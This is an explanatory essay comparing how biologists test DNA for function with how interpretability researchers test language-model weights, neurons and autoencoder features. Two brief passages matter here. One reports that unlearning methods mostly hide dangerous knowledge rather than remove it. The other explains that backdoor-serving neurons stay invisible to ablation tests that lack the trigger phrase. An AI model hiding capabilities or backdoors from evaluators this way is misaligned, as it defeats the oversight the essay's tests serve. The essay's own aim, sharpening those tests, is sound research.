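In yeast, the effect of deleting a gene can depend heavily on the test conditions. Researchers have made a collection of yeast strains that each lack one gene. When yeast has plenty of food, about 80% of its genes can be deleted individually with no obvious effect. In 2008 Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues ran 1,144 tests that exposed the strains to drugs and other stresses. In at least one of these tests, 97% of the deletions affected growth.

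If both figures are right, at least 77 of every 80 genes that looked dispensable in good conditions mattered in some other condition. But running so many tests can produce false alarms. If each test wrongly flagged one in 1,000 inert genes, then 1,144 independent tests would flag about 68% of inert genes at least once. The 97% figure is therefore convincing only if the threshold for an effect is strict. The experiment also tested genes, which nobody had thought were mostly junk, so its results are better evidence about deletion tests than about non-coding DNA.

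A language model can also pass a test that is too easy to reveal damage. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023), Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues studied pruning, which means permanently setting some of a model's weights to zero, usually to make the model smaller and reduce the computation it needs. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero. Engineers could often remove many of these with little loss of performance, and a common conclusion was that the small weights were redundant. Yin and colleagues suspected that they mattered for harder tasks. They used "junk DNA" to mean parts that people wrongly dismiss, which is almost the reverse of what Ohno meant.

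They needed a way to vary the difficulty of a task, and they tried six:

| What they varied | Easier | Harder | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples available for retraining | many | few | RoBERTa-Base |
| Options in a multiple-choice question | 2 | 4 | Vicuna-7B |
| Text supplied with a trivia question | a short passage containing the answer | a long passage, or none | Vicuna-7B |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 5 | 0 | Vicuna-7B |
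| How far the model scores below people | 17.5% | 60.4% | Vicuna-13B |
| Form of the answer | choosing an option | writing the answer | Vicuna-7B |

In all six settings, pruning did more harm to the harder versions. The clearest example is the fourth setting, where removing the smallest 14% of weights did not lower the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when the prompt included five worked examples, but did when it included none. On some tasks, removing only 10–20% of the weights caused a significant drop in accuracy.

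The researchers got similar results with SparseGPT and Wanda, two methods that choose more carefully which weights to remove. These methods preserved performance on easy tasks better than on hard ones, so an engineer who checked only easy tasks would overestimate how much the careful selection helped. The pattern was less clear for quantization, which saves memory by storing weights less precisely instead of removing them.

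Yin and colleagues also asked whether retraining could repair the damage. The small weights might matter because of the values they already hold, or only because they give the model something to adjust when it learns a new task. To separate these explanations, the researchers retrained four versions of RoBERTa:

| Version | Small weights at the start | Small weights during retraining |
|---|---|---|
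| Intact | original values | free to change |
| Frozen | original values | fixed |
| Pruned | zero | fixed at zero |
| Regrown | zero | free to change |

The two versions that kept the original values did best. On easier tasks, the researchers could freeze 90% of the weights without any loss of performance, and on harder ones up to 70%. The regrown version did worse than the frozen one, even though retraining could change its regrown weights. The original values therefore contained something useful that retraining didn't restore.

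The paper calls this damage irreversible, but the experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. The researchers retrained the models on data for particular tasks, a tiny amount compared with the text used to train a language model originally. More retraining on general text might have restored much of what the models had lost.

Some of the link with difficulty may also come from the scoring. The researchers divided each drop by the intact model's score, so a fall from 80% to 76% counts as 5%, while a fall from 40% to 36% counts as 10%. Intact models tend to score lower on harder tasks, so the same loss in percentage points looks larger on those tasks. The number of answer options also skews the comparison. A model that falls from 60% to pure guessing loses 17% of its score with two options and 58% with four.

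"Difficulty" also covers several things here. A model may do badly without worked examples because it can't infer the expected format, and badly on trivia without a passage because it has lost the fact. Pruning could affect these differently. The models are also old and small (RoBERTa dates from 2019, and the larger Vicuna has 13 billion parameters), so 14% may not be the safe limit for a current model.

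The experiments are still good evidence against judging weights by one easy test. The smallest 14% of the weights were dispensable when the prompt included five examples, but they mattered when the examples were missing.

### Backups

A deletion can also look harmless because another part does the same job. *Shadow Enhancers Are Pervasive Features of Developmental Regulatory Networks* defines two parts as functionally redundant when they can perform the same or similar tasks, so that neither is essential on its own.

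Suppose that parts A and B can each do a job alone:

| Parts present | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A and B | 100% |
| B only | 100% |
| A only | 100% |
| Neither | 0% |

Someone who tests the parts one at a time will find that removing either A or B has no effect. Removing both destroys the function, even though the two separate results suggest that it is safe. If a researcher removes one part and then the other, all the harm appears at the second step, so the researcher attributes it to whichever part was removed second.

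In a 2018 study, Marco Osterwalder and colleagues deleted ten enhancers of limb genes in mice, one at a time, and saw no noticeable change in the limbs. But when they deleted certain pairs, the mice had extra digits or thigh bones of abnormal length. According to Elnitski and Ovcharenko, the team also found more than 1,000 genes with at least five enhancers that seemed to overlap in activity. Deleting a single enhancer may therefore often fail to show what it does.

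A partial backup can be enough. An enhancer of *Etv2*, a gene that embryos need to form blood and blood vessels, provides about 60% of the gene's activity. *Differential Etv2 threshold requirement for endothelial and erythropoietic development* reports that mice without the enhancer looked normal, but embryos died if they had only one copy of the gene and that copy lacked the enhancer. If each copy normally contributes half of the activity, the normal-looking mice had about 40% of the usual amount and the dying embryos about 20%. The threshold for survival was somewhere between those levels, so mice with two copies of the gene could lose the enhancer and still look normal.

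Geneticists can exploit this by weakening a system before they test it. In Osterwalder's experiments, deleting enhancers had stronger effects in mice that already lacked one copy of the gene that the enhancers control.

Language models also have backups. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads were mainly responsible for copying "Mary" to the end. When the researchers ablated all three, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5%. Other heads that had contributed little before had started copying the name.

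In 2023, Tom McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters while it was recalling a fact, and found that a later layer often compensated. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. It is unclear why models do this. Dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training, rewards backups, but this model was trained without it.

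Self-repair makes a part's total effect smaller than its direct effect. The direct effect is what the part itself adds to an answer's score. The total effect is how much that score changes when the part is removed and the later layers respond. For example, if a head adds 4 to the right answer's score, and a later head adds 3 more than usual when a researcher ablates the first, the score falls by only 1. The deletion test therefore measures only a quarter of the first head's direct effect.

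In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found self-repair across several families of models, on ordinary text as well as on specially chosen prompts. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original score. Part of it doesn't require a backup. Before a transformer makes its prediction, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If ablating a head makes the stream smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other evidence for the same answer. Rushing and Nanda found that this could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

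Deleting components in pairs is the obvious remedy, but the number of pairs grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and a researcher could easily test them all. The roughly 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs. Even a test of every pair would miss a job that any one of three components can do.

Researchers therefore have to choose which parts to remove together. *The future objectives of the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium (IMPC)* (Kubo, Oguchi and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for enhancers. The consortium has already studied about 10,000 genes, using mice that each lack one of them. Under the plan, it would delete an enhancer alone only if no others lie nearby. It would first delete a tight cluster of enhancers as a single block. If several active enhancers are scattered around a gene, it would usually either delete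 them together or not make the mouse. The aim is to remove the likely backups too, so that a deletion with no effect is informative.

A similar plan could work for networks. A researcher could look for heads that become more active after an ablation and then ablate those too. This would find the backups that respond to the test prompts, but there might be others.

### Functions spread over many parts

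A function can also survive a deletion because many parts each do a little of it. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.1 to the right answer's score, and with all of them working, that score is 5 higher than the next-highest one. Ablating one neuron reduces the lead to 4.9, so the model still gives the right answer. Ablating 50 neurons removes the lead.

Each of these neurons contributes all the time, unlike an idle backup. A researcher who measured the lead could detect the loss of a single neuron, while one who checked only the answer would conclude that each of the 100 was unnecessary. With a true backup, even the lead can stay the same after a single ablation.

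Facts in language models seem to be spread out in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Earlier researchers had seen this as a reason to give up on studying individual neurons. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled facts through several paths that Shone and Dunlap could interpret. So it can be possible to interpret how a model recalls a fact even if no single neuron is necessary for it.

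This also makes knowledge hard to remove. "Unlearning" methods train a model to lose dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and engineers check the result by asking the model questions about the subject. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested several of these methods and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than delete it. A loss of ability can therefore mislead as well, because a model that fails the questions may still contain the knowledge needed to answer them.

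Function can be spread across part of a genome in a similar way. Mice need the *Sonic hedgehog* limb switch to grow normal limbs, but *The Conserved Sonic Hedgehog Limb Enhancer Consists of Discrete Functional Elements* reports that they can do without some parts of it. Several overlapping deletions, which together removed 44 highly conserved base pairs, had no effect on the limbs. Neither did a larger deletion that removed those 44 base pairs and other conserved sequence from the same half of the switch.

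The researchers pointed out that they had bred the mice in ideal conditions and with a uniform genetic background. In fruit flies, backup enhancers help embryos develop normally under environmental stress, and the conserved base pairs in the limb switch might matter in similar circumstances.

A stretch of DNA that an animal can lose safely might still cause harm if it mutates, because a mutation can add activity as well as remove it. Changes to the limb switch can produce extra fingers this way. Snetkova and colleagues tested 74 altered enhancers, and four gained activity, either in new tissues or more consistently in the usual ones.

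### Rare functions

Average loss can also hide the effect of removing a part that rarely matters. Suppose that a neuron matters on one token in 100,000 and that ablating it raises the loss on that token by 5. This divides the probability of the right token by about 148, which would take it from 90% to 0.6%, for example. But the average loss rises by only 0.00005.

For a model with an average loss of 2, that is an increase of 0.0025%. Deleting 1,160 neurons like this one would produce the 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues accepted when they silenced weak neurons, if each mattered on different tokens. Their result doesn't show that any such neurons exist, but the average loss couldn't rule them out.

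The test text may not contain any tokens that depend on the neuron. A random sample of 100,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing none, and a researcher would need about 300,000 tokens for a 95% chance of including at least one. If the ablation also causes random changes in loss on other tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the researcher would need about 16 million tokens to detect an average rise in loss of 0.00005.

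It is much easier to look at the tokens where the loss rose most. A jump of 5 stands out among changes of about 0.1, so a few hundred thousand tokens would probably be enough. The researcher could then write similar passages to check whether the effect repeats.

Some neurons have a rare second function. Tigges and colleagues describe one that responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare "tornado" mode. A deletion test on text that mentioned Colorado but no tornadoes could miss that mode.

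Even a very large sample will not reveal a neuron's role if the relevant input never occurs in ordinary text. Researchers sometimes train a model with a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Neurons that serve only the backdoor could be off on every token of a test that lacks the phrase. Zero ablation would then have no effect, either on average or on the worst token.

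## Activity as evidence of function and the need for random controls

Cells often transcribe and bind DNA by accident, and even an untrained network computes activations, so activity alone is weak evidence of function. To judge whether activity indicates function, a researcher needs a random control, which is the result of the same test on random DNA or an untrained network.

### What a positive result is worth

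Suppose a test detects activity in 80% of functional stretches of DNA and in 70% of random ones. A biologist runs it on 1,000 stretches. Of these, 100 are functional, and the other 900 behave like random DNA:

| | Functional | Not functional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 80 | 630 | 710 |
| Inactive | 20 | 270 | 290 |

Before the test, each stretch had a 10% chance of being functional. An active stretch now has an 11.3% chance (80 in 710), so the biologist has learned almost nothing about whether it is functional.

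A positive result multiplies the odds of function by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of functional parts that test positive divided by the share of non-functional parts that do. Here it is 0.80/0.70, or about 1.14. A stretch of DNA would need positive results from 17 independent tests like this one to have even odds of being functional. Biochemical tests are rarely independent, because DNA in open chromatin is also more likely to bind proteins.

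If the test detected activity in only 1% of random stretches, there would be 9 false positives instead of 630, and an active stretch would have a 90% chance of being functional. The test would detect 80% of functional DNA in both cases, so we can't judge it by that figure alone.

### Activity in random DNA

Transcription factors, which are proteins that control genes, recognize short sequences that often occur by chance. Most recognize about 6 base pairs, according to Sandwalk (2014). Random DNA contains any given six-base sequence about once every 4⁶, or 4,096, base pairs, so a random genome as long as ours would have about 760,000 copies. A ten-base sequence would occur about 3,000 times.

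Proteins don't bind every stretch of DNA that matches their preferred sequence. *Random Genome, Naked Genome* (2012), a post on the blog The Finch and Pea, reports that CRX, a transcription factor in light-sensing cells, binds 328 regions of mouse chromosome 1. A given six-base sequence should occur about 48,000 times by chance on a chromosome of that length. Binding is therefore better evidence of function than a matching sequence, but how much better depends on how often the protein would also bind random DNA.

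Mike White and colleagues ran a control of this kind for gene regulation. They made 1,300 random sequences by scrambling pieces of genomic DNA and tested each with a reporter gene, whose output is easy to measure. Most of the sequences changed the gene's output, and each sequence's effect was reproducible. In *Finding function in the genome with a null hypothesis* (The Finch and Pea, 2013), White suggests calling a class of sequences functional only if its results depart from the spread of results for random sequences. The team tested the sequences on small circles of DNA outside the chromosomes, so the results don't reflect any restraint that a chromosome imposes.

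Random DNA can be more active than natural DNA. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a 2026 review, reports that about 10% of short random sequences work in the bacterium *E. coli* as promoters, the places where transcription starts. About 60% do after a single mutation. New promoters arise about three times as readily from random DNA as from the bacterium's own DNA, which has fewer near-matches to the sequences that activate genes. This suggests that selection can suppress activity as well as create it.

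### The random genome experiments

*The ENCODE project* (Eddy, 2013) proposed a much larger control, in which biologists would put millions of base pairs of random DNA into a cell and compare its activity with the natural genome's. If the two were about equally active, ENCODE's 80% figure would be very little evidence of function.

Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024) tried a smaller version in *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*. They built a copy of the human gene *HPRT1* and its surrounding DNA, about 101,000 base pairs in all, with the bases in reverse order. Reversal destroys the gene and its switches but preserves the proportions of the four bases and the pattern of repeats. The team put the normal and reversed versions into yeast and mouse embryonic stem cells.

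In yeast, both versions were active along their whole length. They produced about as much RNA as an average stretch of yeast's own genome, which is densely packed with genes, and transcription started at about three times as many places per 100,000 base pairs. The researchers inserted a gene that yeast needs to make histidine, a nutrient, at eight of these places. All eight insertions let the yeast grow without added histidine, so accidental transcription can be strong enough to express a working gene.

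In the mouse cells, the normal version worked but the reversed one was silent. Sequencing found at most four RNA fragments from the reversed version, compared with 10 to 30 from a typical gene-free stretch of the mouse genome. Reversal had made C followed by G almost four times as common, and mammalian cells often place a repressive histone mark on DNA rich in that pair. But when the researchers removed every such pair, the mark disappeared and the DNA stayed silent.

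This result is evidence against the idea that mammalian cells transcribe whatever DNA they contain. But it comes from one sequence in one type of cell, and Camellato and colleagues think the sequence may have been too short. Even non-conserved genes for long non-coding RNAs occur only about once every 50,000 to 100,000 base pairs in the human genome. If accidental starting points for transcription were equally common and fell at random, a stretch of 101,000 base pairs would have a 13–37% chance of containing none.

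A longer test is possible because a group in Japan created a human cell line with 35 million base pairs of plant DNA. Plants don't have human regulatory sequences, so Brett Adey and Austen Ganley at the University of Auckland are using this DNA as a stand-in for a random genome. Sandwalk (2025) quotes their view that background noise can explain "a large amount" of the activity ENCODE saw, but they had not yet published the experiment.

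In the 2024 thesis *Guiding future genomics research through machine learning*, Luthra used a machine-learning model to predict how active random DNA would be in human cells. When Luthra shuffled individual bases, which preserves only the proportion of each base, the model predicted very little activity. When the random DNA also matched how often each pair of neighboring bases occurs in the local human sequence, the model predicted much of the activity of natural DNA. Neither of Camellato's reversed versions had the natural frequency of neighboring C–G pairs, so their inactivity in mouse cells doesn't directly contradict this result, which is still only a prediction.

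Luthra also found abundant transcription of human DNA in yeast, consistent with Camellato's results. But yeast doesn't transcribe everything. *Sequence-dependent activity and compartmentalization of foreign DNA in a eukaryotic nucleus* (2025) reports that bacterial genomes put into yeast were either transcribed or silent. Eddy discusses the contrast between the yeast and mouse results in *Mammalian cells repress random DNA that yeast transcribes* (2024).

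### Junk is not random DNA

The right control for a genome is DNA that resembles its junk, and even a small error in the control can matter. Suppose 80% of a genome tests as active, including all of its functional DNA. If a fraction *r* of the junk is also active, the functional fraction is

*f* = (0.80 − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

| Share of junk that is active, *r* | Functional share of the genome, *f* |
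|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 78% | 9% |

Much of the human genome's junk consists of dead transposons, and some of them still carry promoters that once helped them spread, so junk may be more active than random DNA. If all junk were instead as inactive as the reversed DNA in mouse stem cells, activity would be excellent evidence of function, and ENCODE's critics would be wrong. In the table, raising *r* from 70% to 78% reduces the functional share of the genome from a third to less than a tenth, and no experiment so far has measured *r* that precisely.

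### Known genes and their surroundings

Cooper and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing known genes with natural DNA. Each gene had about ten background stretches, which lay roughly 1,000 to 5 million base pairs away on either side. They chose their 30 measurements from 98 candidates. They also gave every sequence a random number between 0 and 32,767, and a measurement that separated genes from background no better than this number would be useless.

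To score each measurement, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. For any cut-off, take the share of genes above it and subtract the share of background stretches above it. The size of the largest gap, over all possible cut-offs, is the KS statistic. It is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The ranges below cover protein-coding genes and genes for short and long non-coding RNAs:

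| Measurement | KS statistic |
|---|---|
| Conservation | 0.12–0.84 |
| Transcription | 0.36–0.82 |
| Three selected histone marks | 0.18–0.49 |
| Open chromatin and DNA methylation | 0.12–0.32 |
| Proportion of G and C bases | 0.15–0.30 |

Open chromatin, one of the signals ENCODE counted as evidence of function, was about as informative as the proportion of G and C bases, which anyone can calculate from the DNA sequence alone.

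Transcription can rank near the top even though merely detecting it is weak evidence of function, because genes and background differ mainly in how much RNA they produce. For example, a KS statistic of 0.82 could mean that 90% of genes and 8% of background stretches exceed a certain RNA level. In a mixture of 100 genes and 1,000 background stretches, 90 genes and 80 background stretches would exceed that level, so 53% of the sequences above it would be genes. If the biologist instead accepted any detectable RNA, all the genes and 75% of the background might pass. Only 12% of the sequences that passed would then be genes, barely more than the 9% in the original mixture.

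Active genes are overrepresented among known genes, especially among long non-coding RNAs, because researchers discovered many of those by sequencing RNA. Conservation only weakly separated long non-coding RNA genes from background, with a KS statistic of 0.12 to 0.24.

### Autoencoders on untrained networks

An untrained network is much easier to make than a random genome, because a researcher only has to replace the weights with random numbers. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the trained and the random versions.

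For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had a language model describe each one from passages that activated it. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the description to predict whether those tokens activated the feature. The score is the chance that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, but in the largest model the scores were similar. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

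Another control suggests why random networks score so well. In a trained network, the researchers replaced the list of numbers representing each incoming token with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The scores fell to about chance. A network with random weights, by contrast, still represents the word "river" the same way each time it appears. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for that word, and the description "the word river" will be accurate even though the network has learned nothing about rivers.

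The features did differ in a way the score didn't capture. In the trained networks, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random networks, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. But variety alone doesn't prove abstraction, since features in the noise control also responded to many different tokens.

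Heap and colleagues also cite a study in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. Individual words often correspond to useful concepts, while a useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, depends on the arrangement of the board. Structure in random networks may therefore look more meaningful on language than on other data.

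### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. They fixed either the features' directions or the encoder, which computes the features' strengths, at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let the directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

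They tested how well each version reproduced the activations and how well it could be used to edit a fact. A successful edit might change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

| Version | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
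| Fixed random directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues describe their controls as matching fully trained autoencoders. That is roughly true of the milder version, which also scored 0.88 for interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained one. But this version isn't very random, because it had plenty of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction that training favors, while two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with fixed random parts did clearly worse at both tasks. With fixed random directions, the autoencoder left 42% of the variance unexplained instead of 15%.

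The result is more damaging for sparse probing, a test that looks for a single feature that can identify a concept, such as the language of a passage. Fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained autoencoder, while guessing would score 0.50. The autoencoders had at least 73,728 features to choose from, so even if only one in 10,000 tracked a given concept by luck, about seven would do so.

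Korznikov's team also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed most of the rare ones, which an inspector may care about most. The team criticizes the tests and doesn't conclude that autoencoders are useless.

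### Random directions

Researchers have also compared autoencoder features with random directions in a network's activations. The comparison is fair only if the random directions have the same advantages as the features. For example, an autoencoder usually learns a cut-off for each feature and sets weaker activations to zero, which removes a lot of noise. *AutoInterp Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* reports that the features were still easier to interpret than random directions or neurons when tested without the cut-off.

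A badly chosen control direction can also make an ordinary result look strange, as it did with the autoencoder errors that Gurnee studied. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Daniel (2024) found that some earlier controls subtracted the original activation as part of the change, and replaced them with a control that didn't use that activation.

Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their study of what neurons do. These baselines matter because neurons would not be special if arbitrary directions also had a few easily described functions. The study's 95% accuracy at predicting when a neuron fires also depends on the control, which was random text. The description "Colorado" easily separates passages about Colorado from random ones, but passages about Utah would be a harder test.

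As with transcription, strong activity is better evidence of function than activity alone. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

### Features that supposedly track reasoning

Even a control made of real text can fail if it differs from the test text in more than one way. To find "reasoning features", researchers often compare a model's step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and pick the features whose activity differs most. But step-by-step solutions also contain words like "wait" and "therefore" more often, so the chosen features may respond to those words rather than to reasoning.

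Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested whether such words were enough to activate the features. They took the 100 most promising features from each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45–90% of the features became more active.

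For features that the inserted words did not explain, the researchers had a language model write counterexamples. One was a complaint about a noisy coffee machine in the chatty style of a model thinking aloud. The language model also reworded genuine reasoning to make the feature less active without changing the meaning. None of the features they analyzed passed all the tests, which required a feature to be active on reasoning, stay inactive on text that only sounded like reasoning, and stay active when reasoning was reworded.

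The sparse autoencoder's training objective may help explain this. Suppose the word "wait" always adds 0.5 along one direction, while the reasoning itself adds 0.1 along each of 100 others. The reasoning then accounts for 80% of the squared length of the activation. If the autoencoder has a feature for each direction, a penalty on feature strengths with weight λ sets any component below λ/2 to zero. With λ = 0.4, the cut-off is 0.2, so the autoencoder keeps "wait" and discards all 100 components of the reasoning. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for an idealized model, which they don't claim describes everything that happens in training.

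Their test is strict because they tried several ways of inserting words and classified each feature by the largest effect, which raises the number that seem to depend on words. A feature for "wait" could also help a model reconsider an answer, so its response to the word doesn't rule out a role in reasoning. Testing for such a role requires changing the feature and seeing whether the model reasons differently. When the team amplified the highest-ranked features, performance on the benchmarks they tried changed little. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the label "reasoning feature", but they don't show that the models lack internal reasoning.

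### Which control fits which claim

| Claim | Suitable control |
|---|---|
| A stretch of DNA is more active than chance would explain | Random DNA with the same length and the same frequencies of neighboring base pairs, tested in the same type of cell |
| The activity is more than a leftover from an old transposon | Dead transposons of the same family and similar age |
| A measurement can pick out genes across the genome | Non-genic DNA of the same length, in a realistic ratio to genes |
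| A feature reflects something the network learned | The same method applied to the network with random weights |
| Training the autoencoder found the feature | An autoencoder with fixed random directions or a fixed random encoder |
| A direction in the activations is special | Random directions with the same spread as real activations and the same cut-off |
| A description captures what activates a neuron | Similar passages that the description says should not activate it |
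| A feature tracks reasoning | Text with the same words but no reasoning, and the same reasoning in other words |
| A feature affects the model's output | A random but realistic change of the same size at the same point in the network |

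## Traces of selection in genomes and of training in networks

Deletion tests and activity measurements show what a DNA sequence does now. Biologists can also look for evidence that natural selection has kept the sequence from changing, which bears directly on whether it is junk. Training also leaves traces in a network's weights, and some of these may show whether a weight was useful.

### Measuring conservation

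Over tens or hundreds of millions of years, bases that matter for reproduction have mostly stayed the same while others have mutated. Ponting (2023) calls this pattern a "survivorship bias" in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*.

Biologists align the genomes of many species, which pairs each human base with its counterparts in the other genomes. They then look for places that have changed less than a sample of DNA that they presume is free of selection. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* used a random million base pairs of old transposons as its neutral sample. It then ran the standard programs phyloP, which can score each base separately, and phastCons, which looks for conserved runs of bases.

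Comparing two species isn't enough to tell whether selection has preserved a single base, because about two-thirds of neutral bases match between humans and mice anyway. But ten neutral bases in a row have only about a 2% chance of all matching.

Comparing more species makes each base more informative. *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome* compared 34 mammals. Across their family tree, a neutral base should have changed 5.83 times on average. If changes occur at random, the chance that such a base never changed is *e*⁻⁵·⁸³, or about 0.3%. In a genome of 3.1 billion base pairs, that still leaves about 9 million neutral bases unchanged by chance. The researchers therefore looked for clusters of slowly changing bases and found 1.35 million, with an average length of 159 base pairs.

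Estimating how much DNA selection maintains is easier than identifying the individual bases. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, part of the 240-mammal Zoonomia project, lists about 101 million bases that pass a strict test for conservation, or 3.5% of the human genome. The project's estimates of the total under selection are at least three times as high. Conservation scores for the whole genome can differ clearly from those of neutral DNA even if nobody can tell which borderline bases are responsible.

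### What conservation misses

A recently evolved function leaves little trace in the genome. Since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated, about 0.6% of bases have changed on the human side, so a neutral stretch of 100 base pairs has a 55% chance of being unchanged. A 100-base-pair switch that became essential just after the split would look much the same.

The Zoonomia researchers also listed the bases most conserved among 43 primates, with a cut-off that made the list as long as the one for mammals. Only about 47 million bases are on both lists. Some of the bases found only on the primate list may have functions specific to primates. But the researchers made the two lists with different programs, and comparing closely related species provides less evidence about each base, so the mismatch overstates how much function is new.

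Selection can also favor change. Mattick and Dinger argue that it has done so in many of the sequences that control genes, because changes in them helped species adapt. Such sequences could change as fast as neutral DNA or faster.

Ponting (2017), in *Biological function in the twilight zone of sequence conservation*, recommends studying genetic differences within a species to find functions that comparisons between species miss. If a sequence matters now, selection keeps harmful variants of it rare, even if it acquired its function recently. Ponting concludes from such data that most of the biochemically active DNA without strong conservation is not functional.

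The neutral sample is another weak point. Mattick and Dinger's objection that old transposons may not be neutral also applies to the usual alternative, positions in genes where any of the four bases gives the same protein. *Interpreting mammalian synonymous site conservation in light of the unwanted transcript hypothesis* examined 2.6 million of these positions and found that the conserved ones tend to be G or C. Selection could cause this, but so could variation in the mutation rate or a bias in DNA repair that favors G and C whether or not they are useful. Some biologists measure how often DNA has gained or lost bases instead of counting single-base changes, but Mattick and Dinger think this method is similarly circular.

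As a rough calculation, suppose the genome as a whole changes at 90% of the rate of the sample assumed to be neutral, so 10% of the genome appears to be under selection. If selection had actually prevented change in a fifth of that sample, the true neutral rate would be 25% higher than the sample's rate, and the share of the genome under selection would be 28%. The objection could therefore justify a substantially higher estimate, but reaching ENCODE's 80% would require selection to have prevented change in about 78% of the sample, which is an extreme assumption.

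### Effects too small for selection

Even a perfect neutral sample would not reveal functions whose effects on fitness are far below Kimura's threshold of one divided by the effective population size.

Let *s* be the loss of fitness from carrying two copies of a mutation, with one copy doing half the harm, and let *N* be the effective population size. Under Kimura's theory, such mutations become universal in a population at

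2*Ns* / (*e*²ᴺˢ − 1)

times the rate of neutral ones. With the human *N* of about 10,000, the formula gives these rates:

| Loss of fitness from two copies, *s* | Rate of change compared with neutral DNA |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 31% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |

The limit is therefore gradual. Some biologists give it as 1/(2*N*) instead of 1/*N*, which is the same limit if *s* stands for the loss from one copy. When *s* is well below the limit, a sequence changes almost as fast as neutral DNA, even though every mutation in it is slightly harmful.

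The limit also depends on the species. A mutation that reduces fitness by one part in 100,000 is almost neutral in humans, but selection would reliably eliminate it from a species with an effective population of a million. The same sequence could therefore be functional in one species and junk in another, even if it is slightly useful in both.

### Weight decay

In a network, the closest equivalent of a selected-effect function is an effect that lowered the training loss and so caused training to keep the weight that produces it. Training changes a weight only if the loss depends on it, so in the simplest case an unused weight would stay at its random starting value, and its size would not indicate whether it was useful.

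Most language models are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the loss doesn't depend on a weight, nothing counteracts the shrinkage, and after *t* steps its value is

*w*(*t*) = *w*(0)(1 − ηλ)ᵗ,

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and λ sets the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the weight loses 0.003% of its value per step. After 100,000 steps it has about 5% left. A useful weight also shrinks, but the loss pushes it back.

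This resembles the way mutations erode DNA that selection doesn't maintain, and it has a similar limit. Suppose the loss is lowest when a weight equals *w*\* and rises on either side with curvature *H*. With the simplest training method, the weight settles at *w*\* × *H*/(*H* + λ). If *H* is 0.1, the same as λ, the weight settles at half of *w*\*. If *H* is 0.001, it settles at about 1% of *w*\*. Weight decay can therefore erode a weight that is slightly useful, or very useful on rare inputs.

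In practice, the size of a weight is a poor guide to its usefulness, partly because the learning rate usually changes during training. If the rate falls steadily from 0.0003 to zero, an unused weight keeps 22% of its starting value, instead of the 5% it would keep at a constant rate. A weight that becomes useless halfway through keeps 69% of the value it had at that point, much as a gene that broke recently still looks almost intact.

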